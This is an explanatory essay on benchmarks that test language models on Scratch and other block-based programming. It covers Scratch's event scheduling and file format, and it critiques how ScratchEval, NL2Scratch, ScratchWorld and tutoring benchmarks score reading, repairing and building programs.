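Grading uses what appears on the screen, but Tran and colleagues left visual quality out of the score, along with security and code readability. An ugly application can therefore score 100% if it works.

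### Repairing the Scratch editor

In all these tasks, the agent still makes every change by editing code as text, though a screenshot can help it find a fault and a browser can help it check the result. One of the 17 projects in SWE-bench Multimodal is scratch-gui, the editor in which children build Scratch programs by joining blocks. SWE-agent with GPT-4o solved none of its 11 tasks in 2024. These tasks require changes to the editor's JavaScript, so an agent could solve all of them without joining any blocks. Multiple-choice questions about pictures of Scratch programs don't require joining blocks either, because they only test whether the agent can read the programs.

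## How block-based programs differ from text code

Scratch's blocks only fit together where they make grammatical sense, so programmers can't leave out a bracket or misspell a command. A Scratch program can still have errors in its logic or timing.

### A falling apple and a bowl

A Scratch project has a stage and sprites, which are the characters and objects on it. Each sprite has its own scripts (stacks of blocks), sounds and costumes (the pictures it can switch between). A hat block at the top of a script sets the event that starts it, such as a click on the green flag or a key press. Scripts can also start one another by broadcasting a message.

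Suppose an apple falls from the top of the stage and the player moves a bowl to catch it. The game ends after three misses. Written out as text, the bowl's script is:

```
when green flag clicked
switch costume to [bowl v]
broadcast [new game v] and wait
repeat until <(lives) = (0)>
  set x to (mouse x)
end
switch costume to [broken bowl v]
stop [all v]
```

The apple has a script that prepares each game:

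```
when I receive [new game v]
set [lives v] to (3)
go to x: (0) y: (170)
```

Another of the apple's scripts makes it fall and takes away a life when it lands.

Scratch variables keep their values between games, so `lives` is 0 after a lost game. When the player clicks the flag again, this happens:

1. The bowl's script sends "new game" and pauses.
2. The apple's script sets `lives` to 3 and moves the apple to the top.
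3. The bowl's script continues, finds that `lives` is not 0, and lets the player move the bowl.

Now suppose the programmer picks the "broadcast" block instead of "broadcast and wait":

1. The bowl's script sends "new game" and goes straight on to the loop.
2. `lives` is still 0, so the loop ends before it has run once.
3. The bowl breaks and all scripts stop, including the one that would have set `lives` to 3.

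Every later click ends the same way. But if the author saved the project with `lives` at 3, the first game works normally, so a test that runs only one game would pass the faulty version.

Si, Han and colleagues (2026) plant eight kinds of bug in real projects for *ScratchEval*, a benchmark of Scratch repairs. One kind replaces a block with another that has the same colour and differs by two words. The correct repair is to change that block back.

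### Which script goes first

A HumanEval function usually runs from top to bottom and returns a result. Scratch scripts take turns running, as *The Invisible Scheduler* (Feng, Shi and Si, 2026) describes. By default, the program advances 30 times a second. A script keeps control until it reaches certain points, such as the end of a pass through a loop, a timed wait or a "broadcast and wait". Ordinary movement blocks don't give up control, so if a script moves a sprite twice in a row, the player never sees the first position.

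When someone clicks the green flag, the scripts of the front-most sprite start first, followed by those of the sprite behind it, and so on. No block shows this order, and dragging a sprite in the editor brings it to the front. In one student's game, a virus sprite resets the score and a robot sprite ends the game when the score reaches four. If the student drags the robot to tidy up the stage and saves the project, the robot's script will run first. The score will still be four from the last game, so the script will stop everything before the virus resets it, even though no blocks have changed.

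Feng and colleagues tested 767 real programs to see whether the order mattered. Among programs with more than one possible order, behaviour changed in 26.4% of those from a course and 18.2% of those from a random public sample. Many of these changes may be harmless. In half of the affected programs, the competing sprites mainly shared the supply of random numbers, so a new order may only change which sprite gets which number. The order decided whether the program met a stated requirement in only 5 of 427 student submissions with more than one possible order. A grader who opens one of these 5 projects could fail a program that worked when the student last ran it.

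### The saved file

Scratch saves a project as a ZIP file that contains its pictures, its sounds and a text file in JSON, a common format for structured data. As Griebl, Fein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Applicability of Language Models to Block-Based Programs*, explain, the JSON file lists the blocks in an arbitrary order. Each block has an identifier and records the identifiers of its neighbours. The bowl's broadcast block would look roughly like this, with short identifiers in place of Scratch's long random ones:

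```
"b3": {
  "opcode": "event_broadcastandwait",
  "parent": "b2",
  "next": "b4",
  "inputs": {"BROADCAST_INPUT": [1, [11, "new game", "m1"]]}
}
```

The timing bug changes `event_broadcastandwait` to `event_broadcast` and nothing else. To find out what happens next, a reader has to look up block `b4`, which could be anywhere in the file.

The message also has an identifier, `m1`, and variables work the same way. Documentation on the software registry JSR shows that a variable menu stores both the visible name and the identifier. According to Si and Zhang (2026), in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs*, Scratch uses the identifier when it runs the program. If an apple sprite and a banana sprite each have a private variable called `speed`, the block "set speed to 5" looks identical in both but changes a different variable in each. A tool that compares only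 names might treat these two variables as one. It might also report that no script receives a message if someone renames the message without changing its identifier.

The apple game above is written in scratchblocks, a notation that puts each block on its own line and indents the contents of loops. In an example from Scratch's documentation, the JSON entry for a single hat block has ten properties, including the block's position on the screen. In scratchblocks, the same block is `when [space v] key pressed`. *NL2Scratch* (Do, Ballenghien and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models write Scratch programs from English descriptions, uses scratchblocks because it is compact and keeps the program's structure.

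The short form normally leaves out the identifiers, so readers have to know which sprite a script belongs to before they can tell which `speed` it means. It also leaves out the pictures, which can affect what a program does. Si and Zhang point out that deleting a costume can renumber the rest, and a script elsewhere may depend on those numbers.

### The case for testing more than text

When Zhang and colleagues introduced ScratchWorld, a benchmark of Scratch tasks, they complained that HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench are confined to text, as are older collections of bugs such as Defects4J and QuixBugs. This is accurate, and it also holds for current practice, since none of the nine benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues collected from leading model reports is block-based. But this gap in coverage doesn't show that models are bad at Scratch.

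One reason to cover block-based programs is that many people use them. *Raven* (2026), which presents a system for grading Scratch projects, reports that Scratch has over 100 million learners. Zhang and colleagues argue that teachers have little time for each pupil and that an AI assistant could help. Adults use similar tools in low-code work, which replaces most written code with visual parts. Griebl and colleagues mention block languages for industrial robots. *A Matter of Representation* (Iskandar, Bedri and Tsen, 2025) adds Unreal Engine's Blueprints, which game designers use for prototypes, and n8n, which engineers use to connect AI agents to other services.

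These numbers are a good reason to test any model that will teach Scratch or build Blueprints. They matter less to a company that wants an agent to maintain a Python project, because a Scratch score would be weak evidence of how well the agent does that work.

The argument about training data is more relevant to interpreting a coding score. Iskandar and colleagues point out that models have learned from a huge supply of ordinary code, while visual languages have received little attention. A test in a less familiar language could help show how well a model can program beyond the kinds of code it has seen most often. Scratch programs are plentiful, though. Griebl and colleagues downloaded 2.7 million public projects in less than a year. But AI companies may collect little Scratch code for training, because each project is a ZIP file rather than a page of text.

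### Whether blocks are just another kind of text

One objection is that a language model doesn't need to see any blocks. A saved Scratch project already contains the program as JSON text, so an agent with a command line could unzip the project, edit the file and zip it up again. On this view, Scratch is one more programming language with an awkward syntax, and models that can already work in Python, Java and Rust should be able to learn it.

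The objection is correct about format, but working with Scratch takes two abilities, and serialisation affects them differently. The first is understanding an event-driven program, in which scripts start in response to events, share variables and take turns. The model needs this ability whether it reads JSON, scratchblocks or a screenshot. In the apple game, for example, it has to work out that the loop will check `lives` before the other script has reset it.

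Text-based programs can have the same kind of bug. A web page written in JavaScript responds to clicks and messages, and two parts of a Python program can access the same data at the same time. HumanEval leaves out such bugs because its tasks are single functions, not because they are text. A text benchmark with more event-driven tasks could therefore close part of the gap that Zhang and colleagues describe.

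The second ability is building the program on the screen by finding the right block and dropping it in the right place. Serialising the program as text removes the need for this.

### How predictable blocks are

Even as text, block programs may not suit language models as well as ordinary code does. Griebl and colleagues measured how well a model could predict the next block. Ordinary code is full of brackets, semicolons and other symbols that are easy to predict, and Scratch has almost none of them. A Java function that prints "Hello world!" ten times has 39 tokens. The Scratch version has three blocks, or five tokens counting the markers for the start and end of the script.

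Researchers trained simple statistical models on 100,000 public projects and tested them on another 10,000. The best model predicted the next block from the previous three tokens, using a vocabulary of 137 blocks. Its top prediction was correct 36.3% of the time, and its top three included the correct block 56.8% of the time. In an earlier study by other researchers, the top prediction of a similar model for Java was almost 20% more accurate. Block shapes made some predictions easier, much as syntax does in text. When the next block was a diamond, the shape for true-or-false conditions, the top three predictions included the correct block 75% of the time, compared with 52% for ordinary commands.

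Griebl and colleagues also trained a small transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, on 500,000 projects. Its first prediction was correct only 33.8% of the time. They suspect that the other scripts in a sprite made its predictions worse, because these scripts appear in the order the user created them and may be unrelated to the one being completed.

Block code was harder to predict, but this doesn't make it harder to write correctly. A correct guess in Scratch is a whole command, while one in Java may be only a bracket. The Java and Scratch figures also come from separate experiments, and a small network trained only on Scratch is a poor guide to what a large model of 2026 can do. Block code was still regular enough to help find bugs. In ten students' versions of a fruit-catching game, the ten least likely sequences of blocks in each program contained 63% of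 the bugs, compared with 29% for ten random sequences.

### The same program in two formats

A model's score can depend heavily on the text format. Iskandar and colleagues measured this with ScratchTest, a set of 20 requests such as making a sprite move in a square until the user presses the space key. They rewrote 53 of Scratch's 107 built-in blocks in Python, without a stage or any pictures, so a movement block only prints a line such as "moved 10 steps". The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had to return a graph in JSON, with blocks as nodes and the connections between them as edges. The researchers checked the results by hand.

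In one format, the model first listed all the blocks and then listed each connection once. In the other, every block had its own list of connections, so the model had to write each connection twice, once at each end. Each request ran five times in each format:

| Format | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Blocks first, then connections | 75% |
| Connections listed inside each block | 49% |

With the second format, the model often left out one end of a connection or joined two outputs together. Accuracy in the better format fell from 75% to 65% when the reference list of available blocks didn't state what type of value each connection accepts, such as a number or a piece of text. Adding descriptions in English made no measurable difference.

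The 26-point gap between the formats is large, but it was measured on 20 requests and may differ on others. Iskandar and colleagues report a very small probability that the gap arose by chance, but their calculation compares repeated runs of the same requests, so it can't show how much the gap would vary with new requests. Stronger models may also make fewer mistakes of this kind.

Like the weaker format, Scratch's own file format records the link between two blocks in both of them. This might make it harder for a model to edit, though ScratchTest didn't include the real file format. *EmbeddedKittens* (2026), a study of ways to represent Scratch code, cites earlier research in which models did better with scratchblocks than with Scratch's JSON. *LitterBox+* (2025), a tool that finds and explains bugs in Scratch projects, converts the projects to scratchblocks before giving them to a model.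 Both papers suggest that models know the notation from the Scratch forums, where people use it to help each other. For example, in the thread *New to Scratch! What does broadcasting do?*, KingOfAwesome58219 used it to explain the "broadcast" and "broadcast and wait" blocks to a beginner.

A low score on a Scratch benchmark can therefore mean that the model misunderstood the program, or only that it struggled with the format. If the benchmark claims to measure understanding, the effect of the format is construct-irrelevant variance. Testing the same model on the same tasks in several formats would help separate this effect from misunderstanding.

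### Building on the screen

ScratchWorld offers the same 83 tasks in two modes to separate understanding a program from building it. In composite mode, the agent reads the program as text and changes it with commands such as `add_block` and `connect_blocks`. In primitive mode, it gets a screenshot and a list of the items on the screen, and has to click, type and drag. The best success rate was 78% in composite mode and 14% in primitive mode, so most of the difficulty in primitive mode came from operating the editor.

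Zhang and colleagues want agents to use the editor so that pupils can watch each step instead of reading advice and working out where to click. An agent that only has to deliver a finished Scratch project can edit the file directly, so the mouse score matters mainly for tutoring and for visual tools that an agent can operate only through their interface.

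## How well models read, write and repair Scratch programs

Many tests of how well models handle Scratch don't use the editor. The model receives a program as a picture or text and answers in text, so its score depends on understanding and writing programs, not on dragging blocks. Two of these benchmarks are named ScratchEval. In one, models answer questions about pictures of scripts, and in the other, they repair faulty projects.

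### Questions about pictures of scripts

Fu, Luo and colleagues (2025) published the picture benchmark in *ScratchEval: Are GPT-4o Smarter than My Child?* They adapted its 305 multiple-choice questions from China's Lanqiao Cup, a national programming competition. Each question has a picture of a Scratch script and four possible answers. There are 133 questions about mathematics, 99 about logic, 59 about graphics (such as which drawing a script produces) and 43 about where a sprite ends up or which way it faces. Some questions belong to two categories.

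These are the five best of the ten models they tested, all from 2024:

| Model | All | Position and direction | Graphics | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.8% | 59.5% | 47.5% | 49.5% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 45.0% | 40.5% | 45.8% | 42.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.9% | 50.0% | 45.8% | 42.4% | 44.7% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.7% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 44.4% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3% | 35.7% | 35.6% | 37.3% | 45.5% |

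InternVL2, the weakest of the ten models, scored 22.3%, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing. Fu and colleagues conclude that most models were weaker at mathematics and logic than at graphics and position. Their figures only weakly support this, since Gemini and Claude both did better on mathematics than on graphics. The position category is also so small that one question is worth more than two percentage points.

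The scores in the table come from a prompt that asked for the letter of the answer and added that "no analysis is required". This makes it much harder to work out a variable's value after several passes through a loop. When Fu and colleagues dropped that instruction for four of the models and added "Let's think step by step", scores improved by 10% to 20%, though none exceeded 70%. Also asking the models to explain the picture helped little more. Current models usually reason before they answer, so the step-by-step scores are the better guide to what the 2024 models could do.

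One question that Gemini got wrong has only two blocks. The first points a sprite in direction −135, and the second turns it clockwise by −90 degrees. In Scratch, 0 is up, 90 is right and −90 is left, so the sprite starts out facing the bottom left. A clockwise turn of −90 is a quarter turn anticlockwise, so the sprite ends up facing the bottom right. Gemini read the numbers correctly, started from the bottom left and turned the sprite anticlockwise, but gave its final direction as directly left. A quarter turn from a diagonal always ends on another diagonal, so this was a mistake in geometry. Fu and colleagues name poor vision as one of the two main obstacles, but better vision wouldn't have prevented this mistake.

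### Planting a bug that tests can detect

The other ScratchEval, by Si and colleagues, is closer to SWE-bench. They searched public Scratch projects for complicated ones, with at least five sprites, 15 scripts and three uses of broadcasts, and chose 100 by hand. Scratch projects have no public history of bugs and fixes like the one on GitHub, so the team created the bugs. A program called Bug Forge adds one to each project:

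1. It selects one of the eight kinds of bug and a place to put it, then makes a small change that it can reverse. The reverse change becomes the reference fix.
2. It prepares short play sessions, such as clicking the green flag and pressing a key.
3. It runs each session five times on the original project and five times on the faulty copy, in Scratch's own engine. Every ten steps of the engine, it records the variables, the messages and the state of each sprite, including its position and costume.
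4. It compares the records. If the score reaches 10 in the original but not in the copy, for example, "the score is 10" can become a test. The condition must hold in at least 90% of the original's runs and at most 10% of the copy's. With five runs of each, that means all five and none.
5. It keeps the bug if the original passes the tests and the copy fails them. Otherwise it tries another place, up to 20 times.

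SWE-bench has a similar rule, but its tests come from developers, while Bug Forge derives its tests from the difference between two runs. This guarantees that the tests detect the planted bug, but not that they accept every good repair. If a repair makes a sprite arrive slightly later than it did in the original, a test of the sprite's position at one moment could fail, even though a player wouldn't notice the delay.

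The model receives the faulty project's code, pictures and sounds. It also gets a short report that describes the symptom, the expected behaviour and how to trigger the bug. It must reply with a list of edits to the project's JSON, each adding, removing or changing one block. The grader applies the edits and runs the project. A repair succeeds if the project loads, doesn't crash and passes every test.

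### Which bugs the models repaired

Si and colleagues also asked the models to describe each project and explain its bug. An explanation counts as correct if it identifies the bug's trigger, type and effect.

| Model | Described the project | Explained the bug | Repaired the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 81% | 66% | 41% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 32% |
| Qwen 3 | 59% | 40% | 23% |

With 100 projects, each repair rate has a margin of error of eight to ten points, so Gemini's lead over ChatGPT could be due to chance. The explanation scores also contain a small mistake, because Gemini can't have given a fully correct explanation in 66% of the projects if it named the right kind of bug in only 65%. Still, all three models explained far more bugs than they repaired.

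The team also measured the edit distance between each model's patch and the reference fix, which is the number of edits that appear in one but not the other. Suppose the reference fix changes "broadcast" to "broadcast and wait", and the model instead adds a one-second pause after that block. One edit is missing and one is extra, so the distance is 2. The average distance was about 4, while the reference fix was usually a single edit. A distance of 4 could mean the right edit plus four unnecessary ones, or three edits that don't include the right one, so the average distance isn't the average number of edits in a patch. A different one-block repair that works would also get a distance of 2, so the measure is stricter than a sensible reviewer would be.

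Behavioural drift measures how differently the repaired project and the original behave when run. It averages the differences in variables, sprites and messages, from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for the greatest possible difference. Average drift was around 0.30, and Si and colleagues conclude that even patches that pass the tests tend to change other behaviour. This figure would be easier to interpret alongside the drift of the unrepaired project, which already behaves differently from the original.

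Some unsuccessful repairs looked plausible. In a project where a script no longer waited for the receivers of its message, models often added a short delay or a loop that checked a variable. A delay works only if the other scripts finish in time. In another project, a block set the variable `target direction` when it should have set `x speed`. A patch that changes the name in the JSON but not the identifier leaves the bug in place, because Scratch uses the identifier to find the variable. A person using the editor would choose `x speed` from a menu, and Scratch would update both. This kind of failure is at least partly a problem with the file format, unlike the failure to restore the wait, which is a problem of understanding.

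Training on similar repairs mostly made Qwen 3's patches tidier. The team trained the model on half of the projects and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The average edit distance fell from about four to about two and the drift fell from 0.30 to 0.15, but the success rate rose only from 23% to 26%, which could be chance.

All these scores come from single replies, in which the model could write at most 2,048 tokens and could not run the project. An agent could have followed the steps in the bug report, seen that its delay was too short and tried something else. The first SWE-bench scores also came from single replies, and agents soon did much better. The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of what an agent could repair, even one built on Gemini 3. Newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra have since replaced the ones in the study.

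### The same bugs in two text formats

A model that understands a Scratch bug may still fail to write the repair in JSON. Fein, Feldmeier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning About Bugs in Learners' Scratch Programs Using Large Language Models*. They used 24 faulty Scratch programs, each with a corrected version. In one, a pirate was supposed to broadcast the message "Happy End!", but the program used a "say" block instead. The words were shown in a speech bubble, and the girl waiting for the message never appeared.

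LitterBox, a program that looks for common mistakes in Scratch code, had found all 24 bugs. The researchers gave its warnings to three models and asked whether each warning was right, once with the faulty program and once with the corrected one, for a total of 48 judgements per model. They also asked the models to repair each faulty program. The models received the programs either as Scratch's JSON or in scratchblocks, the notation with one block per line, and had to write their repairs in the same format.

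| Model | Correct judgements, JSON | Correct judgements, scratchblocks | Bugs removed, JSON | Bugs removed, scratchblocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 of 48 | 36 of 48 | 0 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 47 of 48 | 46 of 48 | 0 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Gemma 3 | 23 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 0 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

The o4-mini model read JSON as well as it read scratchblocks but produced no repairs in JSON, so a low repair score in JSON is poor evidence that a model can't follow a Scratch program. Adding or removing a block in the file also means updating the links in its neighbours. GPT-4o-mini returned a valid project file only once in 24 attempts, and o4-mini did so five times. Gemma 3 did so 20 times but fixed none of the bugs.

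Si and colleagues asked models for a list of edits rather than a complete new file, which should be easier. They also report that badly formed edits rarely caused the plausible-looking failures they studied. The format may therefore have lowered their models' results much less than it did for the three models here, but nobody has run those 100 repairs in scratchblocks to measure the effect.

"Removed" in the table means only that LitterBox no longer gave the warning. Many of the changed programs failed tests of their other functions, and between 16% and 74% passed them all, depending on the model and prompt. One reason for the failures is that the conversion back to Scratch turned any line it couldn't read into a block that does nothing, so a repaired program could lose features.

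Fein and colleagues also had two raters judge the models' explanations. GPT-4o-mini explained what the author had probably misunderstood in all 24 programs, but it correctly described the effect on the running program in only 11 and gave correct steps for reproducing the bug in only 10. Naming the misunderstanding is easier because the LitterBox warning already describes the faulty pattern. To predict what a player would see, the model has to follow the scripts as they run, which it would also need to do to repair a bug without such a warning.

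### Writing scripts from descriptions

NL2Scratch, by Do and colleagues, tests how well models write Scratch scripts from English descriptions. It has 311,648 pairs of scripts and descriptions, and the main test uses 800 of them. The scripts come from real Scratch projects. A program turned each script into a stiff English description, and a language model reworded the description to sound like a child's request without changing any steps or numbers.

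The descriptions therefore leave the model few decisions, and the task is closer to translation than to designing a program. One description includes the sentence "If the a key is pressed, turn right 15 degrees", whereas a pupil is more likely to ask for a game with a spinning cat.

Do and colleagues score a script on up to eleven features, including the event that starts it, its actions, its loops and the numbers in it. For features with several values, they divide the number of values that the script and the description share by the number of different values in the two together. The overall score is the average over the features that apply:

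score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Suppose the description is "When the green flag is clicked, move 10 steps and turn right 15 degrees", and the model's script moves 10 steps but doesn't turn. The event is right, so it scores 1. The script has one of the two actions and one of the two numbers, so actions and numbers each score 0.5. The average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67, which is below the 0.85 that Do and colleagues require to count a script as closely matching its description.

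But a script that moves 15 steps and turns 10 degrees would get a perfect score, because it has the same event, actions and set of numbers. The order of the actions doesn't affect the score either. The scoring program identifies an action by the first words of its line, so it probably treats "broadcast" and "broadcast and wait" as the same action, and would then miss the bug that ends the apple game before it starts. The grader only checks that Scratch can read the script and never runs it, although Do and colleagues call the benchmark executable. They acknowledge that the score doesn't show whether two programs behave alike.

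They report the score in two ways, by comparing the model's script with the description and with the original script:

| Model | Scratch can read the script | Identical to the original | All features match the original | All features match the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.8% | 3.4% | 51.7% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4.1 with 20 examples | 97.6% | 67.8% | 88.2% | 18.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.0% | 2.6% | 25.1% | 10.2% |
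| GPT-4o-mini with 20 examples | 93.4% | 62.1% | 82.5% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on NL2Scratch | 96.8% | 61.6% | 80.0% | 17.1% |

Do and colleagues conclude from the last column that models write scripts that look right but often get the details wrong. The low scores may instead reflect a flaw in the scoring. When given examples, GPT-4.1 reproduced the original script exactly in 67.8% of the tasks but got a perfect score against the description in only 18.9%, so the original script would lose points in at least 48.9% of the tasks. The scoring program looks for set words and phrases in the English text, so it can easily miss an action described in other words. Comparing the model's script with the original avoids this problem, and by that measure GPT-4.1 matched every feature in 88.2% of the tasks.

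Without the examples, Scratch could read only about half of GPT-4.1's scripts and a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's. Including twenty similar scripts in the prompt prevented most of these failures, so many of them came from limited familiarity with the notation. The researchers chose the most similar examples for each task, so some may also have been close to the answer.

Longer scripts were harder. Qwen2.5-7B reproduced 74.9% of the short ones exactly but only 41.0% of the long ones. The benchmark is a weak test of how well models coordinate several scripts, since only 5.4% of the test items contain a named broadcast. The models were also old when the benchmark appeared. GPT-4.1, the strongest, dates from 2025, and some of the others are older.

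### Helping a pupil without giving the answer

SWE-bench scores a model on whether it fixes the problem, but a tutor should help a pupil find the fix. *CSTutorBench* (Lane and Kageler, 2026) tests this with 17 questions about VEX VR, a simulator in which pupils aged roughly 11 to 14 program a robot by joining blocks. In one question, a pupil has tried repeating a command 10 times and then 100 times, and wants to know why the robot keeps stopping. The model sees each version of the pupil's program in XML, another text format. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the answers on eight criteria, such as accuracy, brevity and tone, and a person reviewed the scores.

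The 11 models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, scored from 49% to 89% overall. Their scores for giving a hint without the solution ranged from 6% to 81%. Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter programming model, scored 52%, while the general-purpose Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters, scored 79%. Part of this gap comes from style, because Qwen3-Coder wrote long, heavily formatted answers. But it also scored 53% for accuracy about the blocks and the robot, compared with 85% for Qwen 3.5.

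This is a small study, with one answer per model to each question. Lane and Kageler improved their instructions after seeing the models' first answers and then reused the same 17 questions, so the scores may be somewhat inflated. They haven't tested whether pupils learn more from the models with higher scores.

### Separating the effect of blocks from the effect of the task

None of the studies above gives a model the same task in both Scratch and Python, which would help show whether blocks themselves cause difficulty. Fein and colleagues considered translating Scratch programs into something like Python, but decided against it because the models might have answered with features that Scratch doesn't have. They also chose not to add faulty programs from text-based languages, because those programs have different kinds of bugs and a difference in scores could have come from the bugs rather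 than the language.

Both problems seem solvable. Researchers could write a Python library with the same commands as Scratch and the same rules for how scripts take turns, and forbid models from using anything else. One set of tests could then check what the sprites do in both versions. If a model solved many more tasks in Python, the block format would be the likely cause.

Until someone runs such a comparison, the best clue comes from visual tasks in which models write Python. *Program Synthesis Benchmark for Visual Programming in XLogoOnline Environment* (Wen, Staub and Singla, 2024) uses 85 tasks from a website for schoolchildren. The model has to guide a turtle across a grid, for example to a strawberry in at most six commands. Children solve these tasks with visual commands, but the models wrote Python-style code because their training data included so much Python.

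GPT-4V, which received a picture of the grid as well as a description, solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 13% from the description alone. GPT-4V's code was in the right format 96% of the time, so its programs usually failed because the turtle hit a wall, left the grid or didn't reach its goal. Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, solved none of the tasks, but a version trained on about 87,000 synthetic ones solved 54%, and extra training on the tasks it had failed raised that to 60%. The low scores therefore reflected a lack of training on such tasks at least as much as a lasting limit.

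Newer models also had trouble with a harder test by the same researchers, *TurtleAI* (Wen, Staub and Singla, 2026), in which the model writes ordinary Python to reproduce a drawing. On 102 exercises designed for children in grades 3 to 6, o3 solved 40.2% and GPT-5 solved 27.5%. The grader ignores differences in size, position and line width, and it agreed with human judgements 99.1% of the time, so unfair grading probably doesn't explain the low scores. Training on similar drawings raised Qwen2-VL-72B's score from about 11% to 35%. Its programming errors fell from 30.4% of tasks to 6.9%, but it misread pictures and misjudged angles and distances about as often as before.

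## Building Scratch programs with mouse and screen

To add a block in Scratch's editor, a child finds it in the palette on the left, drags it to a script and drops it beside the block it should join. If the two are close enough, they snap together. Otherwise the new block stays unattached, and clicking the green flag won't run it. A model that answers in JSON or scratchblocks doesn't have to do any of this. Zhang and colleagues tested dragging and dropping in ScratchWorld, which has 83 tasks that an agent can attempt with either text commands or a mouse.

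### The tasks and their tests

In the 20 "create" tasks, the agent starts from an almost empty project and builds something interactive, such as a balloon that adds a point to the score and jumps to a random place whenever the player clicks it. Each of the 20 "debug" tasks contains a planted bug, such as a Pong paddle that doesn't follow the mouse properly. The 18 "extend" tasks ask for a new feature in a working project, such as a fading trail behind the ball in a maze game. The 25 "compute" tasks involve calculation, such as sorting five numbers or recognising palindromes.

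Language models did much of the task drafting. DeepSeek-V3 suggested ideas for create and compute tasks based on expert-written examples. GitHub Copilot suggested bugs and new features for eight of Scratch's official starter projects, and people checked the suggestions. Two of those projects, a maze and an electrical circuit, supplied 18 of the 38 debug and extend tasks.

Copilot also drafted the tests, which run the finished project in Scratch's own engine. For the Pong task, the test moves the mouse to five positions and checks that the paddle follows to within 10 pixels. Any arrangement of blocks that behaves correctly can pass. Annotators built a correct solution to every task and made sure the tests accepted it and rejected a broken version. For debug tasks, the broken version was the project with its original bug. For the others, it was the correct solution with important blocks removed.

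These checks catch useless tests but not weak ones. The palindrome task has three test words: "radar", "hello" and "12321". A program that compared only the first and last characters would pass all three, even though it would wrongly call "abca" a palindrome.

An agent solves a task only if it passes every test. Zhang and colleagues also report the average share of tests passed, but some tests pass before the agent has done anything. For example, one test in the Pong task checks whether a sprite called "Paddle" exists. UI-TARS, a small model designed for operating screens, solved no tasks with the mouse but passed 9.88% of the tests on average.

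### Commands or mouse

Suppose the agent has to make a sprite move 10 steps when someone clicks the green flag, and the flag's hat block is already there.

In composite mode, the agent reads a numbered pseudocode outline of the sprite's blocks, with the available variables and menu choices. Its instructions include a list of Scratch's blocks. It calls `add_block` with the name of the movement block, then `connect_blocks` with the numbers of the two blocks and the placement `stack_after`, and the software joins them.

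In primitive mode, the agent has to find the movement block on the screen, scrolling if necessary, and drag it to just below the hat block. The list that comes with its screenshot gives each item's number, text, position and size. The agent can take one action per reply, and a drag, defined by its start and end points, counts as one action.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result in both modes. With the mouse, it did best in Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), a scaffold that draws lessons from tasks the agent has completed and reuses them on later ones. GPT-5 did almost as well with the mouse and had no such help:

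| Kind of task | Claude Sonnet 4.5, commands | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with AWM, mouse | GPT-5, commands | GPT-5, mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 90% | 25% | 80% | 15% |
| Debug | 75% | 30% | 65% | 40% |
| Extend | 83% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Compute | 68% | 4% | 44% | 0% |
| All 83 tasks | 78.31% | 14.46% | 62.65% | 13.25% |

The two best results come from different scaffolds, but the gap between commands and mouse is large in both. Without AWM, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.31% with commands and 8.43% with the mouse, a gap of 70 percentage points. With AWM in both modes, the scores were 63.86% and 14.46%, a gap of 49 points.

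Switching from commands to the mouse lowered scores least on debug tasks, probably because many bugs can be fixed by just changing a number or a menu choice, or by moving one block. GPT-5 solved 13 of the 20 debug tasks with commands and 8 with the mouse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 15 of the 18 extend tasks with commands, so it evidently knew what to build in most of them, but no agent completed any with the mouse.

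### Sixty single drags

An agent can fail at many points in a long task, so Zhang and colleagues also tested models on 60 tasks that each take a single drag. In half, the agent stacks one block above or below another, and in the other half it inserts a block into a slot or inside a loop or condition. In the first condition, the models saw only a screenshot. In the second they also received a correct start point for the drag, and in the third they received written advice instead, such as to grab a block 10 to 20 pixels from its left edge.

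| Model | Attempts | No help | Start point given | Written advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | First try | 23.33% | 26.67% | 31.67% |
| GPT-5 | Any of three | 35.00% | 46.67% | 51.67% |
| Qwen3-VL | First try | 26.67% | 35.00% | 28.33% |
| Qwen3-VL | Any of three | 33.33% | 40.00% | 51.67% |
| UI-TARS | First try | 1.67% | 13.33% | 16.67% |
| UI-TARS | Any of three | 6.67% | 13.33% | 18.33% |

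The paper's text gives GPT-5's 23.33% as the best first-try result, but its table lists Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, at 26.67%. The difference is two drags out of 60, so neither model is clearly better.

When given the start point, GPT-5 picked up the block correctly in 99% of its attempts but chose a working end point in only 30%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is knowing where to drop a block. When GPT-5 had no help, its unsuccessful end points were on average 36 pixels from the nearest working one, a little less than the height of an ordinary block on the screen.

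The average combines very different results for the two kinds of drag. When GPT-5 received the start point, its success rate within three tries rose from 37% to 73% for insertions but fell from 33% to 20% for stacking. Where the agent should release a block depends on where the mouse is holding it. For a slot, the agent can usually aim at the middle. To stack a block held by the middle, it has to work out where the block's left edge will land, and a supplied start point may make this harder. With written advice that explains in a few sentences how to line up the edges, GPT-5 succeeded at half of the stacking tasks within three tries, so some of the failures came from not knowing how Scratch's blocks snap together.

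To test whether the models had misread the screen, Zhang and colleagues asked 200 questions about screenshots, such as whether two blocks were attached or what number was in a field. GPT-5 answered 90.5% correctly, and they conclude that perception isn't the bottleneck.

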